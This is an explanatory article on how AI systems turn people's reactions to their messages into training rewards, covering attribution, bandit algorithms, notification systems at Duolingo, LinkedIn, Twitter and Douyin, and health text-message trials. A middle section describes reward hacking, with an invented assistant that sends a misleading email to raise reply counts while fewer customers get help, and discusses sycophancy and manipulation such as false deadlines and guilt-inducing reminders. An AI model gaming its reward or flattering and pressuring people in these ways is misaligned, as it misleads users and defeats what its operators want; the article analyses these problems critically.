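# Learning from replies: how AI agents turn responses to their messages into rewards, and what goes wrong

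## How a reply becomes a reward

Many AI systems send messages to people, such as a language app's reminders, texts from a clinic's software, a chatbot's answers and a coding assistant's reports on its work. People reply, correct the system, click a link, leave, or come back the next day. The operator can record these reactions and use them to change what the system sends in future. In machine learning, the rule or model that chooses the next message is a *policy*, and the number that training tries to maximize is a *reward*. Learning from replies means converting reactions into rewards, then adjusting the policy so that it sends more of the kinds of messages that received high rewards.

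Some reactions are *explicit feedback*, a judgement that the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up or a star rating. Others are *implicit feedback*, behaviour from which the operator infers a judgement. For example, the operator may treat a rephrased question as a sign that the first answer failed.

In an invented example, customers of a software company have complained that its program will not export their files. The company's AI assistant sends 1,000 follow-up emails, 500 in each of two versions, with customers assigned to a version at random. The plain version lists three steps that should fix the problem and asks the customer to reply with the result. The warm version thanks the customer for their patience, says that everything should be working now, and asks how they are getting on. The company wants its customers to be able to export their files.

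### Logging the message and finding its reply

Before sending each email, the software writes a row in a log with an identifier for the message, the context (what the company knows about this customer), the version, and the probability with which the policy chose that version, here 0.5. It adds the reward to that row later. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, built this routine into a general-purpose Microsoft service. They wanted the row written at the moment of choice because later steps can make the record wrong. On the MSN news page, editors sometimes locked a story in place over the algorithm's pick, and a typical system would then record the editors' story with the probability of the algorithm's pick. A help-desk worker who rewrites the assistant's email before it goes out would cause the same error.

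*Attribution* means deciding which earlier message, if any, should get the credit for a response. Simple cases are easy to settle in email because, under the standard in Resnick's (2008) *Internet Message Format*, each message has a unique identifier, and a reply copies the identifier of the message it answers into a field called "In-Reply-To". Chat systems can number their sessions and turns instead. *YIELD* (De Lima and Yang, 2026), a collection of 2,281 interviews, court hearings and similar dialogues, gives every dialogue and turn its own identifier.

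When identifiers are missing, analysts use time and content to match replies to messages. Kooti, Aiello and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload*, studied Yahoo Mail data that did not record threads. They rebuilt the threads by grouping emails between the same two people by subject line and sorting them by time. This method merges two separate conversations if both have the subject line "Invoice". A language model can also read an unmatched reply and judge which message it answers. This can match a reply that a customer sends as a new email, but some of the model's guesses will be wrong.

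### From reply to number, and from number to policy

The simplest reward is 1 for any reply within seven days and 0 otherwise. The seven days are the *attribution window*, the time within which a response counts as belonging to a message. The plain version gets a total reward of 220 from its 500 emails, an average of 0.44, and the warm version gets 180, an average of 0.36.

A reply can also become part of a *preference pair*, which is two answers to the same request with one marked as better. The email log contains no such pairs because each customer saw only one version. The company would have to show someone two drafts and ask which they prefer. Developers can use many pairs to train a *reward model*, which predicts how people would rate a message and can therefore score messages nobody has rated. Some replies contain a written correction ("those steps are for Windows, I have a Mac"), which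 can itself serve as training text.

The policy then has to change. A basic method keeps an estimate of each version's value and moves it a little after every email:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

Here α is the step size. If the estimate for the plain version is 0.40 and α is 0.1, a reply raises the estimate to 0.40 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.40) = 0.46. If the next customer doesn't reply, it falls to 0.46 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.46) = 0.414. If α instead shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of emails so far, the estimate is the ordinary average and ends at 0.44.

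A *bandit* is a learning method that repeatedly picks one of several options and favours those that have produced higher rewards. It cannot send the current leader to everybody, because it would learn nothing more about the other version. A common rule is to pick a version at random for a fixed share of messages and send the leader otherwise. Agarwal and colleagues report that MSN's random share was 33%. With two emails, that would give the leader a probability of 0.835 and its rival 0.165, and the log should record these probabilities.

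*Reinforcement learning* (RL) is the broader family of methods that train a policy by making actions that led to higher reward more likely. It can also handle conversations, where one message affects what people say next. Training adjusts a language model's internal weights, because the model has no short list of versions with an estimate for each. In a simple form of this, training makes an email's wording more probable if the email earned more than expected, and less probable if it earned less. If the expected reward is 0.40, a reply pushes the wording's probability up with a strength of 0.6, and silence pushes it down with a strength of 0.4.

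### Late replies, shared replies and a loaded coin

Suppose the company counts only the replies that arrive within one day. The warm version has 150 replies (30%) and the plain version has only 120 (24%), because customers who try the three steps need time before they can report back. Six days later, the plain version leads by 44% to 36%. A policy that had started learning on the first evening would have shifted towards the warm version, even though the plain version ends up with more replies.

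How much delay matters depends on the kind of response. Half of the replies that Kooti and colleagues measured came within 47 minutes and more than 90% within a day, but a few very slow replies pulled the mean up to 1,157 minutes. They studied pairs of people who had exchanged at least five replies in each direction, so customers writing to a company may well be slower. Purchases are slower still. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (2017) cites data from the advertising company Criteo in which 35% of conversions (purchases and other actions the advertiser wants) came within an hour, while about 13% came from ads more than two weeks old.

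The Microsoft service fixed this by waiting the same length of time after every message before learning from it, and recording a default reward, such as 0, if no response had arrived. Fast reactions then no longer affect learning sooner than slow ones. However, the system can't learn from any message until the wait ends, and later responses are missed. With a seven-day wait, a grateful email on the eighth day counts as no response. MSN set the wait at ten minutes because news goes stale quickly.

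Now suppose that 60 of the 220 replies to the plain version came from customers who had already received the warm version two days earlier. "Thanks, it works" may be a response to either email or both. If the agent credits the latest message, the plain version still leads 220 to 180. If it credits the earliest, the warm version leads 240 to 160, and if it splits the credit evenly, the warm version leads 210 to 190. The email standard doesn't resolve this, because it allows a reply to list several parent messages, and some software is written as if there were only one.

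De Lima and Yang use a common RL rule. Each message gets the reward for the next reply, plus the rewards for later replies, which shrink by a constant factor with every further turn. With a factor of one half, the warm version gains 30 points and the score is 220 to 210. None of these rules is correct in itself, because the log does not show which email made the customer write. Sometimes a reply cannot be linked to any email, as when a customer telephones. *Linear Bandits with Stochastic Delayed Feedback* (2018) calls the general case "anonymous feedback", in which the learner sees rewards but cannot tie them to the actions that triggered them.

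Sending the two versions with unequal probabilities causes a different error. Suppose the totals are still 220 and 180, but the assistant no longer chooses the version with a fair coin. Instead, it sends long-standing customers the plain version with probability 0.8 and new customers the warm version with probability 0.8.

| | Plain version | Warm version |
|---|---|---|
| 500 long-standing customers | 200 replies to 400 emails (50%) | 60 replies to 100 emails (60%) |
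| 500 new customers | 20 replies to 100 emails (20%) | 120 replies to 400 emails (30%) |
| Everyone | 220 replies to 500 emails (44%) | 180 replies to 500 emails (36%) |

The warm version does better in both groups and worse overall, because most of the plain emails went to people who reply more anyway. The logged probabilities repair this. *Inverse-probability weighting* divides each reward by the probability of the choice that produced it, so that a reply to a rarely chosen email counts for more:

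estimated value = (1/N) × sum of (reward ÷ probability)

N is the total number of emails, and the sum covers those where the policy being evaluated would have chosen the version that was sent. For "always plain" the estimate is (200/0.8 + 20/0.2)/1,000 = 0.35. For "always warm" it is (60/0.2 + 120/0.8)/1,000 = 0.45, so the order reverses. We can also use the same log to evaluate a policy that nobody has tried. The estimate for sending the plain version to all long-standing customers and the warm one to all new customers is (200/0.8 + 120/0.8)/1,000 = 0.40. Testing that policy with an *A/B test*, which assigns users at random to one of two versions, would require a new trial.

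The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) calls the logged probabilities essential to such estimates, which are right on average and close to the truth only if the probabilities are large enough. If the assistant had chosen some version with a probability of 0.01, one reply to it would count as a hundred and move the estimate by ten percentage points. A version with probability zero would never be sent, so it would have no replies to weight. Sending every version equally often does not always solve the problem when there are many options. In an example from *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), uniform choice often produced small-sample estimates near 0 or 1, and planning data collection around the policy being evaluated cut the error substantially.

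### What the number leaves out

Once the company goes back to using a fair coin, it can score the same 1,000 emails in several ways. For example, it can have a language model sort the replies into friendly and unfriendly, or check the program's records to see whether the customer's export works a week later.

| Reward | Plain version (500) | Warm version (500) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reply within seven days | 220 (44%) | 180 (36%) | Plain |
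| A friendly reply within seven days | 110 (22%) | 135 (27%) | Warm |
| The export works after a week | 310 (62%) | 240 (48%) | Plain |

Customers like being thanked and told that all is well, and fewer of them end up able to export their files. Counting every reply happens to pick the better email here, but it is a poor record of who got help: at least 90 of the customers whose export works after the plain email never wrote back, and each of them scores zero. (How many would have recovered with no email at all is a separate matter, which takes a group that receives none.)

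A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. Proxies can work well. When MSN's system learned from clicks, clicks on one part of the page rose by more than 25% in two weeks, and visits per user and average visit length held steady or improved. Problems tend to start when a policy pushes the proxy beyond the range in which someone has checked that it tracks what people want. If the assistant writes its own emails and any reply counts as a reward, it may learn to send this one: "We have found the cause of your problem. Answer this email and we will send you the fix." Suppose that 350 of 500 customers answer, but after the extra delay only 200 can export their files.

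*Reward hacking* means gaining reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines this precisely by comparing the trained policy with a *base policy*, the behaviour people had in mind when they chose the proxy. Reward hacking occurs when the proxy correlates with the true goal under the base policy, but the policy trained on the proxy does worse on the true goal than the base policy did. In the example, the base policy is the coin flip. Under it, the version that drew more replies also led to more repaired exports, and 55% of customers ended up with a working export. The new email draws replies from 70% of customers but leaves only 40% with a working export, so it meets the definition of reward hacking.

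The correlation requirement excludes rewards that were never sensible. But the threshold is lenient. An email that repaired 56% would pass, although the plain version repairs 62%. Laidlaw and colleagues found the pattern in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood-sugar control, and in language models trained on human ratings. Their remedy penalizes straying from the base policy, and the penalty can be lighter when the proxy and the goal correlate more closely. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition.

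### Sycophancy and manipulation

When the reward depends on a person's reaction, a policy can raise it by influencing the person. *Sycophancy* is telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. If a customer writes that the latest update must have broken the export, an assistant rewarded for friendly replies gains by agreeing, whether or not the update was the cause. According to *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a popular definition of sycophancy is favouring answers that match the user's beliefs over true ones. The definition in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) does not require a factual error. It requires a cue from the user that invites agreement, an answer that moves towards the cue, and a resulting loss of independent judgement or due correction, so warmth alone does not count. There is also no settled way to measure sycophancy. *Sycophancy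 Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identified five ways in which researchers test for it, and none of the studies reviewed measured whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

*Manipulation* is influence that bypasses or exploits people's judgement, through means such as deception or pressure. There is no agreement beyond rough definitions like this one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised March 2026) sorts most accounts into those that stress bypassing reason, often by hidden influence, those that stress trickery, and those that stress pressure. Each kind has difficult cases. If the assistant finds that a false line, "we close your case tonight unless you answer", brings in replies, most accounts would count the line as manipulation because it is trickery. If the assistant sends an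 honest reminder every morning until the customer gives in, only an account based on pressure would count that as manipulation, because nothing is hidden or false. Yet nagging is a standard example of manipulation. Widening the definition to all non-rational influence would make it too broad, since it would then include graphic warnings about smoking.

For systems that learn from replies, the most important dispute about manipulation is over the role of intent. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) counts influence as harmful manipulation only if it *deliberately* circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. A bandit algorithm that keeps using a false deadline because it scored well does not deliberate. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Carroll, Chan and colleagues separate incentive from intent. A system has an incentive to influence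 people if doing so raises its reward in training, and it has intent if it can be understood as planning for that effect. They found no agreed way to measure intent, but warn that leaving it out would count accidents as manipulation.

The philosopher Michael Klenk avoids the problem by making indifference the test. In the version that *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) applies to automated systems, influence is manipulative if it aims to be effective and isn't explained by the aim of showing people reasons. An email chosen purely for its reply rate fits this definition. But the definition may be too broad, since it could also cover much ordinary optimisation, including the warm email if the company keeps it only because it gets friendly replies.

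Harm is no firmer a criterion. Carroll and colleagues give the example of software that orders maths exercises to change what students believe, which is why people use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the line between manipulation and legitimate persuasion contentious, but warns that training on human feedback may reward models for manipulating users. Some philosophers, including Anne Barnhill, doubt that any definition of manipulation will cover every case. Barnhill suggests that, in practice, agreeing on the word matters less than identifying what people object to in the influence, here a false deadline or a daily reminder, and asking whether that kind of influence is acceptable.

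## App notifications at Duolingo and LinkedIn

Phone apps were among the first services to learn from people's responses to messages on a very large scale. People respond to notifications by opening the app, swiping the notification away or turning notifications off, and rarely in words. The service has to estimate how much the notification influenced what they did. In 2020, the language app Duolingo published its method for learning which reminder to send. The professional network LinkedIn followed in 2022 with two papers on learning when to send a notification and when to hold it back.

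### Choosing a reminder at Duolingo

Duolingo sends its learners daily reminders to practise. Its staff write a pool of templates, such as "Time for [language]", and the software previously picked one at random. In *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications*, Yancey and Settles (2020) replaced the random choice with a bandit algorithm that receives a reward if the learner practises within two hours. They used data from about 200 million reminders sent over about five weeks. Duolingo has released these records, which include whether each learner "converted" by practising in time.

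A two-hour attribution window gives quick results, but some of them are wrong. A reminder seen at lunch counts as a failure if the learner practises after dinner. The window also produces false successes, as when a reminder arrives at half past five for someone who always practises at six. This second error may be common, because Duolingo seems to time its reminders by people's habits. Growth Dives' *Duolingo's 6 step reactivation experience* reports that its writer opened the app at 9.36 one evening and then received notifications at 9.06 each night. Deconstructor of Fun, a site about the games business, describes the same half-hour lead.

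If the software picks templates at random, every template gets its share of habitual learners, so the error matters less when comparing templates. But this works only if all templates go to the same kinds of people, and they don't. Some mention a "streak wager", a bet inside the app that the learner will keep up a run of daily practice. Only learners who have placed the bet can receive those templates, and such learners tend to practise whatever the app sends them. In an invented example:

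| | Practised after this template | Practised after another template, when this one was eligible | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager template | 60% | 62% | −3% |
| General template | 22% | 20% | +10% |

On raw rates, the wager template looks almost three times as good as the general one. Among the people who could have received it, though, it did slightly worse than the alternatives. Inverse-probability weighting cannot fill this gap, because the wager template has no chance of going to learners without a wager. Yancey and Settles instead score each template against the other templates sent on occasions when it was eligible:

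score = (rate when sent − rate when eligible but not sent) ÷ rate when eligible but not sent

The score is an average, so it can hide differences between groups. Duolingo found that "Time for [language]" worked very well for people learning Chinese but was usually not the best choice for people learning English.

The records also confirmed a novelty effect: a reminder works especially well on someone who has never seen it, and less well with repetition. An ordinary bandit would find the best template and wear it out. The algorithm therefore subtracts a penalty that fades with time:

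adjusted score = score − g × 0.5^(d/h)

Here d is the number of days since this learner last saw the template, g is the initial penalty, and h is the number of days the penalty takes to halve. Suppose a template has a score of 0.10, with g at 0.08 and h at ten days, and a rival template the learner has never seen has a score of 0.05. The day after the learner sees the first template, its adjusted score is about 0.025, which is lower than the rival's. From the seventh day, it is higher again. The bandit then draws a template at random, with better odds for higher adjusted scores.

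In an A/B test, the bandit raised the number of daily users by 0.5% and the retention of new users by 2%, compared with a control group that received random picks from the same pool. Years of earlier tests had already improved that pool. The machine-learning engineer Vicki Boykis (2022) defines these measures in *Duo, the Push, and the Bandits*. Daily users are the people who use the app on a given day. New users had created their accounts less than 48 hours before their first notification in the test, and retention is the share who come back a given number of days later.

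This result is stronger evidence than the template scores because it doesn't depend on the two-hour window. The company counted everyone in each group, whatever made them open the app. But both groups received reminders, so the test shows only that choosing among templates works better than picking one at random. It doesn't measure how much people would have practised without a reminder.

### Uplift at LinkedIn

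*Uplift* is the chance of a response if a message is sent, minus the chance if none is sent. LinkedIn was already using uplift when *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2022) described the company's system for news that can wait, such as a colleague's work anniversary. Each user has a queue of these notifications, and every few hours the software decides whether to send the one at the top.

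The existing rule relied on a model that predicted two probabilities: that the user would visit within a set time after a notification, and that they would visit in the same time without one. The software sent the notification if

(chance of a visit if sent − chance if not sent) ÷ chance if not sent > τ

where τ is a threshold that the engineers chose. With invented numbers for two users:

| | Visits if sent | Visits if not sent | Uplift | Uplift ÷ rate if not sent |
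|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional user | 30% | 20% | 10 points | 0.50 |
| Heavy user | 90% | 85% | 5 points | 0.06 |

With a threshold of 0.2, only the occasional user gets the notification. A system that rewarded any visit after a message would make the opposite choice, because 90% is more than 30%, and would send most of its notifications to people who would have visited anyway.

Dividing by the no-message rate adjusts for how active a person is, but it also favours people who almost never visit. If a notification raises someone's chance of visiting from 1% to 2%, the ratio is 1.0, twice that of the occasional user, whose chance rises from 20% to 30%. But LinkedIn would need to send 100 such notifications to gain one visit on average, compared with ten for the occasional user.

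If the threshold τ were zero, the software would send every notification that raised the chance of a visit at all. Yuan and colleagues expected that this would almost surely annoy people and reduce their visits in the long run. A higher threshold holds notifications back for moments when they would raise that chance by more. The model could not learn the right threshold from its data, so engineers had to look for it in live tests, and each round of tuning took one to three weeks.

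### From one notification to a sequence

A deeper problem was that the rule judged each notification separately. Suppose someone ignores notifications on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, sees a "3" on the app's icon on Thursday, and opens it. No single notification caused the visit. Yuan and colleagues argue that crediting one notification is often inaccurate, and sometimes impossible, because people respond to the whole sequence. One earlier method credited visits to the number of notifications sent in a week, but it treated seven notifications in one afternoon the same as one a day.

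Their alternative was to train a policy by reinforcement learning on a series of decisions to send or not to send. The reward is a visit before the next decision, and the policy tries to maximize the total

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward after the current decision, r₁ the reward after the next one, and so on. The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later visits count. Suppose that sending now brings one visit immediately and none in the next three periods, while waiting brings no visit now and one in each of those three. With γ at 0.9, waiting is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 2.44, against 1 for sending. With γ at 0.3, waiting is worth only 0.42, and the policy sends.

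The policy uses a neural network to estimate this total for each option, given the person's situation: when they last visited, how many notifications they received in the past week, and how many are waiting unseen. Training moves each estimate towards the reward that followed plus γ times the highest estimate for the next situation. If people who have just received many notifications tend to visit less afterwards, the low estimates for that situation gradually lower the estimates for the decisions that led to it.

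LinkedIn doesn't have to identify which notification caused which visit, because visits that would have happened anyway raise the estimates for sending and for not sending alike, and only the difference between the two affects the choice. Comparing the two requires a log that contains both choices in similar situations, so LinkedIn made some decisions at random for a small share of users. The policy was trained *offline* on one week of this log, so it did not experiment on people while it was half-trained.

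Offline training can easily produce a bad policy. In a simulation of the notification queue, Yuan and colleagues trained 128 policies on the same data with different technical settings, and only 38 earned more reward than the policy that had generated the data. They needed a way to pick a good policy before trying it on users. Weighting by logged probabilities is harder for sequences than for single emails, because the weights for each decision are multiplied together. If the app had decided by a fair coin flip every four hours, a week would contain 42 decisions, and a week in which every decision happened to match the new policy would get a weight of 2⁴², or more than four trillion.

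The researchers instead grouped similar situations and weighted each by how much more often the new policy would lead to it. In the simulation, their estimates varied less than those made by multiplying weights over the whole history, and were less biased than those corrected only for the latest decision.

They then compared the best candidate with the uplift rule in a one-week A/B test. A second LinkedIn team (Prabhakar, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to urgent notifications in *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their reward added visits and predicted clicks and subtracted a penalty for each notification sent. They tested two training methods against an existing system that also used predictions and a threshold.

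| Change against the existing system | Yuan and colleagues | Prabhakar and colleagues, plain method | Prabhakar and colleagues, conservative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | +0.30% | no significant change | +0.24% |
| People visiting in a week | not reported | −0.69% | +0.18% |
| Notifications sent | −3.49% | +7.72% | −1.73% |
| Click rate | +4.53% | −7.79% | +2.26% |

LinkedIn adopted Yuan and colleagues' policy and the conservative version of Prabhakar and colleagues' policy for all users. Both increased visits with fewer notifications.

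The plain and conservative methods aimed at the same kind of reward, so the plain one failed because of how it learned. Training of this kind always builds on the option with the highest estimate. If the log contains few examples of an option, its estimate may be far too high by chance, and the policy will choose it because of the error. A system can therefore pester people even if its reward penalizes this. The conservative method lowers the estimates for options that are rare in the log.

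In Yuan and colleagues' test, users also clicked to "unfollow" a type of notification 4.37% less often, mostly because the app sent fewer notifications. Per notification sent, unfollows fell by only about 0.9%, so the overall drop is weak evidence that users were happier.

### Costs that arrive after the window closes

Notifications can do harm that shows up long after measurement ends, as people get used to them and stop reading, or turn them off for good. Suppose that one more notification brings an average of 0.1 extra visits but has a 0.2% chance of making the recipient turn notifications off. If future notifications would have brought that person 60 extra visits over the next year, the expected loss is 0.002 × 60 = 0.12 visits, which is more than the gain. A one-week test would capture only about 0.002 visits of that loss, so the notification would look worthwhile.

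Yuan and colleagues trained and tested their policy within a week, which they list as a limitation. A high discount factor gives later visits more weight, but it doesn't provide evidence about them.

O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Should I send this notification?*, studied this problem at Twitter, now X. They point out that a policy that considers only the current notification will always send it, because the user might open it and can't open one they never received. Twitter's logs showed that people who had ignored several notifications in a row were less likely than usual to open the next one. Some of this drop may have other causes, since someone who opens notifications only at weekends would produce the same pattern however many Twitter sent. The team therefore assumed that only a fraction of the effect was causal, worked out the best policy for several values of that fraction,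 and tested the policies for 33 days.

The baseline was a rule that sent a notification if its predicted chance of being opened was high enough. Sending everything, within the existing daily limits, increased notifications by 16.8% and daily users by 0.41% but lowered the open rate by 12%. The best learned policy, which assumed that a fifth of the effect was causal, sent 5.8% fewer notifications, raised the open rate by 8% and increased daily users by 0.20%. Policies that assumed a larger causal effect sent even fewer notifications and lost daily users.

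Sending every notification produced the most daily users, even over a month, partly because anyone who opens a notification counts as a user for that day. The number of people who kept notifications switched on did not change significantly in any group. Few people switch them off in a given month, so even this longer test could not show how large the delayed harm was.

### What these systems do in 2025 and 2026

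LinkedIn has since tested a successor, a *decision transformer*, which Ocejo, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers*. The model learns from past sequences which actions tend to precede which reward totals. The engineers set a target at around the 70th percentile of the totals in the logs, and the model predicts the action that fits. Compared with the conservative method, it increased visits by 0.72% and sent 1.68% fewer notifications, with no significant change in the click rate. The tests again lasted one week each.

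Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, runs a notification system that also sets the time of its next decision. In *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give the system a positive reward when a person becomes active and a negative one when a person withdraws permission for notifications. Notifying someone who is already active earns no further positive reward. In a 14-day test, the number of days on which people used the app rose by 0.28%, and the number of people who withdrew permission fell by 1.9%.

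In one of their comparisons, a version trained directly on the totals in the old logs gained users at first, but its advantage then shrank to almost nothing, so a short test would have been misleading. A version that estimated the value of later decisions step by step, as LinkedIn's did in 2022, kept its gain. The researchers left such value estimates out of the part that schedules the next decision because they feared its very noisy data would lead to reward hacking.

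Services differ widely in how many notifications they send. Some Douyin users receive more than 30 in a day, though the new system cut the share who do by 9.3%. Duolingo sends at most two a day, according to Deconstructor of Fun. Cailyn Hansen, a former Duolingo engineer, describes an experiment that stopped sending certain notifications to learners who had already practised that day. It cut more than 11 million notifications a day and still added a record number of daily users.

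Language models now write some of the notifications too. In *PushGen* (2025), a model drafts several texts for a short video and a reward model picks one. The developers checked these picks against users' clicks. *PushDualGen* (2026) describes a model at the Chinese video service Kuaishou that chooses the video and writes the text, and trains every day on logs of clicked notifications. In a 14-day test on about 150 million users, half of whom got the new system, clicks rose by only 0.43%, but the rate at which people marked the videos as disliked fell from 0.053% to 0.033%. The gain was therefore mostly in what people found after clicking, which a reward based on clicks alone would not have measured.

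Duolingo dealt with the novelty effect by waiting before repeating a template, but a language model can instead reword the same reminder every day. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026) reports that a template's click rate usually falls 15–25% over 30 days, and that PushGen's messages still drew 18% more engagement than templates after four weeks. This is good for people who want the reminders, but constant rewording makes it harder for others to protect themselves by learning to tune out a familiar message.

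### Do more visits mean that people benefited?

Duolingo has more reason than most to count a response as a benefit, because its bandit earns its reward when someone practises and most learners installed the app to practise. Boykis makes this argument as a user. One frequent reminder makes her feel "super guilty every time", but she forgot much of her Italian when she took a month off, so she concludes that the company's interest in bringing her back matches her own.

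People can still practise without learning much. In Android Authority's *These are the 8 Duolingo changes I want to see* (2026), a user with a 1,125-day streak describes winning points in a word-matching game while "barely learning anything", and sometimes using a loophole to keep the streak alive after a tiring day. Either activity counts towards Duolingo's daily users. The company knows about the problem. According to IEEE Spectrum's *How Duolingo's AI Learns What You Need to Learn*, it often faced trade-offs between how much people learned and how engaged they were.

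Duolingo's post about the bandit says that most people have swiped away a reminder and "probably felt a bit guilty in the process". On the third day, the writer of the Growth Dives newsletter received the notification "I'm afraid of people who skip their lessons. Do one now!" If guilt gets people to practise within two hours, a guilt-inducing template earns a high score, and their discomfort affects the data only if it drives them away. In 2020, staff wrote every template and the bandit could only choose among them, so there was at least a human check. A model that writes its own text and learns from clicks can find new ways to make people feel guilty, unless someone reviews what it writes.

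For LinkedIn, a visit is weaker evidence of benefit. It may lead to a job or to ten minutes of idle scrolling, and both earn the same reward. O'Brien and colleagues say that opening a notification does not guarantee that the user got any value from it. The best evidence that users benefited is that LinkedIn's policies interrupted them less often while visits rose. Fewer interruptions are an improvement for anyone who found the old volume annoying, but they are weak evidence that the extra visits were worth making.

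Duolingo could measure how its reminders affect learning by withholding them from a random group for some months and then giving everyone a language test. Some health programmes similarly measure patients' health as well as their replies. LinkedIn has no equivalent test because people visit it for many different reasons, so it would have to ask them afterwards whether the visit had been worth their time.

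## Health text messages rewarded by what people do

Three American trials, run between 2020 and 2024, measured the behaviour that their messages were meant to change. Phones counted steps, electronic pill bottles recorded doses, and toothbrushes with sensors timed brushing. The algorithms received no reward for replies, so flattering patients or provoking them into answering could not increase the reward unless they also walked more, took their pills or brushed their teeth.

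### Walking more: DIAMANTE

The DIAMANTE trial sent texts about walking to people with diabetes and symptoms of depression. Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, recruited 195 people from San Francisco's public clinics and online, and randomly assigned them to three groups for 24 weeks. All three groups received a weekly question about their mood, and the control group received nothing else. The random group also got daily texts chosen at random from a bank of messages, some reporting the previous day's steps and others giving encouragement or advice.

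For the adaptive group, a bandit algorithm chose which types of message to send from the same bank and at what time of day. Its reward was the number of steps the person took over the coming day. It used *Thompson sampling*, which keeps a range of plausible values for the effect of each option, draws one value from each range and picks the option with the highest draw. An option with little data has a wide range, so it sometimes has the highest draw and the algorithm tries it again.

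The researchers analysed 168 people and fitted a straight line to each group's daily steps. The last row below adds the first two.

| | Adaptive | Random | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily steps at the start | 3,197 | 3,698 | 3,480 |
| Change over 24 weeks | +606 (19%) | +59 (1.6%) | +136 (3.9%) |
| Daily steps at the end | 3,803 | 3,757 | 3,616 |

The adaptive group's daily count rose by 3.6 steps each day (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 4.8), significantly faster than in either of the other groups. But the adaptive group finished only 46 steps ahead of the random group. It also started lowest, although the differences at the start were not statistically significant. If that low start was partly a temporary dip, the group's count would have risen somewhat anyway. The confidence interval is probably also too narrow, because the model gave each person their own starting level but assumed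 that everyone in a group shared the same trend.

The comparison with random messages is valuable because both groups' texts came from the same bank, but it doesn't isolate the choice of content because the algorithm could also send nothing. It skipped the feedback message 6% of the time, against 19.5% in the random group, and the motivational message 9% of the time, against 24%, so the adaptive group got about 18% more messages. Volume alone is an unlikely explanation, since the random group received about 1.6 texts a day and gained no more than the control group. The trial supports the combination of content, timing and volume but doesn't show which part mattered. The advantage was clearest among the 63 clinic patients, and the three groups' trends did not differ significantly among the 105 people recruited online.

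### Taking pills: REINFORCE

*The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024) reports a smaller trial at a Boston hospital. The researchers gave electronic pill bottles to 60 people with type 2 diabetes and assigned 29 of them to receive daily texts for six months. The other 31 got only an introductory text and occasional reminders to connect their bottles.

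The reward was the share of the previous day's doses that the patient had taken, as recorded by the bottles, so one dose out of two earned 0.5. A bandit algorithm used these rewards to choose what kind of text to send next. For example, a text could stress the benefits of taking the medicine or the dangers of skipping it, mention loved ones, or report how many days that week the patient had taken their pills. The algorithm also took into account whether the patient had already taken that day's medicine.

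Patients who received texts took 74.3% of their doses on average, compared with 67.7% in the control group. Adjusting for differences between the groups, such as education and the number of medicines, raised the gap from 6.6 to 13.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 to 27.1. The result is encouraging but imprecise, and it depends heavily on the adjustment.

REINFORCE compared personalised texts with almost no texts. It had no group that received random or generic texts, so a fixed daily reminder might have worked just as well. Lauffenburger and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to test the largest effect the programme could have.

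Some evidence suggests that the algorithm learned. The share of daily variation in pill-taking accounted for by the message features rose to more than 40% by the end. But a model can get better at predicting who takes their pills without its messages having any effect. Patients took 91% of their doses on days when the text reported their recent record, and about 76% on days when it mentioned loved ones. The algorithm may have sent the reports to patients who were already taking their pills, much as Duolingo's streak-wager reminders went to people who practised anyway.

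### Brushing teeth: a reward with a cost

Oralytics is an app for people at risk of dental disease, who use it with a sensor-equipped toothbrush. Twice a day, an algorithm decides whether to send the user a prompt. According to *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022), the prompts offer feedback, dental advice, or the chance to win a gift for the user or a favourite charity.

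Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, set out the reward:

quality = seconds of brushing − seconds of pressing too hard, up to a maximum of 180

reward = quality − cost

The maximum keeps the algorithm from encouraging people to brush for too long. The cost is zero if the algorithm sends nothing. If it sends a prompt, the cost depends on the past week, with recent days counting for more:

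- 100 if the person's average quality is above 111 seconds and they received a prompt on more than about half of the occasions.
- Another 100 if they received a prompt on more than about 80% of the occasions, however well they brush.

These were the planned values in 2022. The cost is there because a prompt today can make people ignore prompts next week, the same kind of fatigue that commercial apps face. Ideally, an algorithm would send a prompt only if

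quality if sent − quality if not sent > loss of future quality caused by sending

LinkedIn's policies learned about later effects from a very large log. Oralytics would have only 140 decisions from each of about 70 people, so its designers chose a simpler bandit algorithm. A bandit considers only the immediate reward, which amounts to assuming that the right-hand side is zero. The cost replaces that zero with 0, 100 or 200, which Trella and colleagues call a crude proxy for the real loss. Experts picked the thresholds because the earlier brushing studies had sent no prompts and so provided no evidence about when people tire of them.

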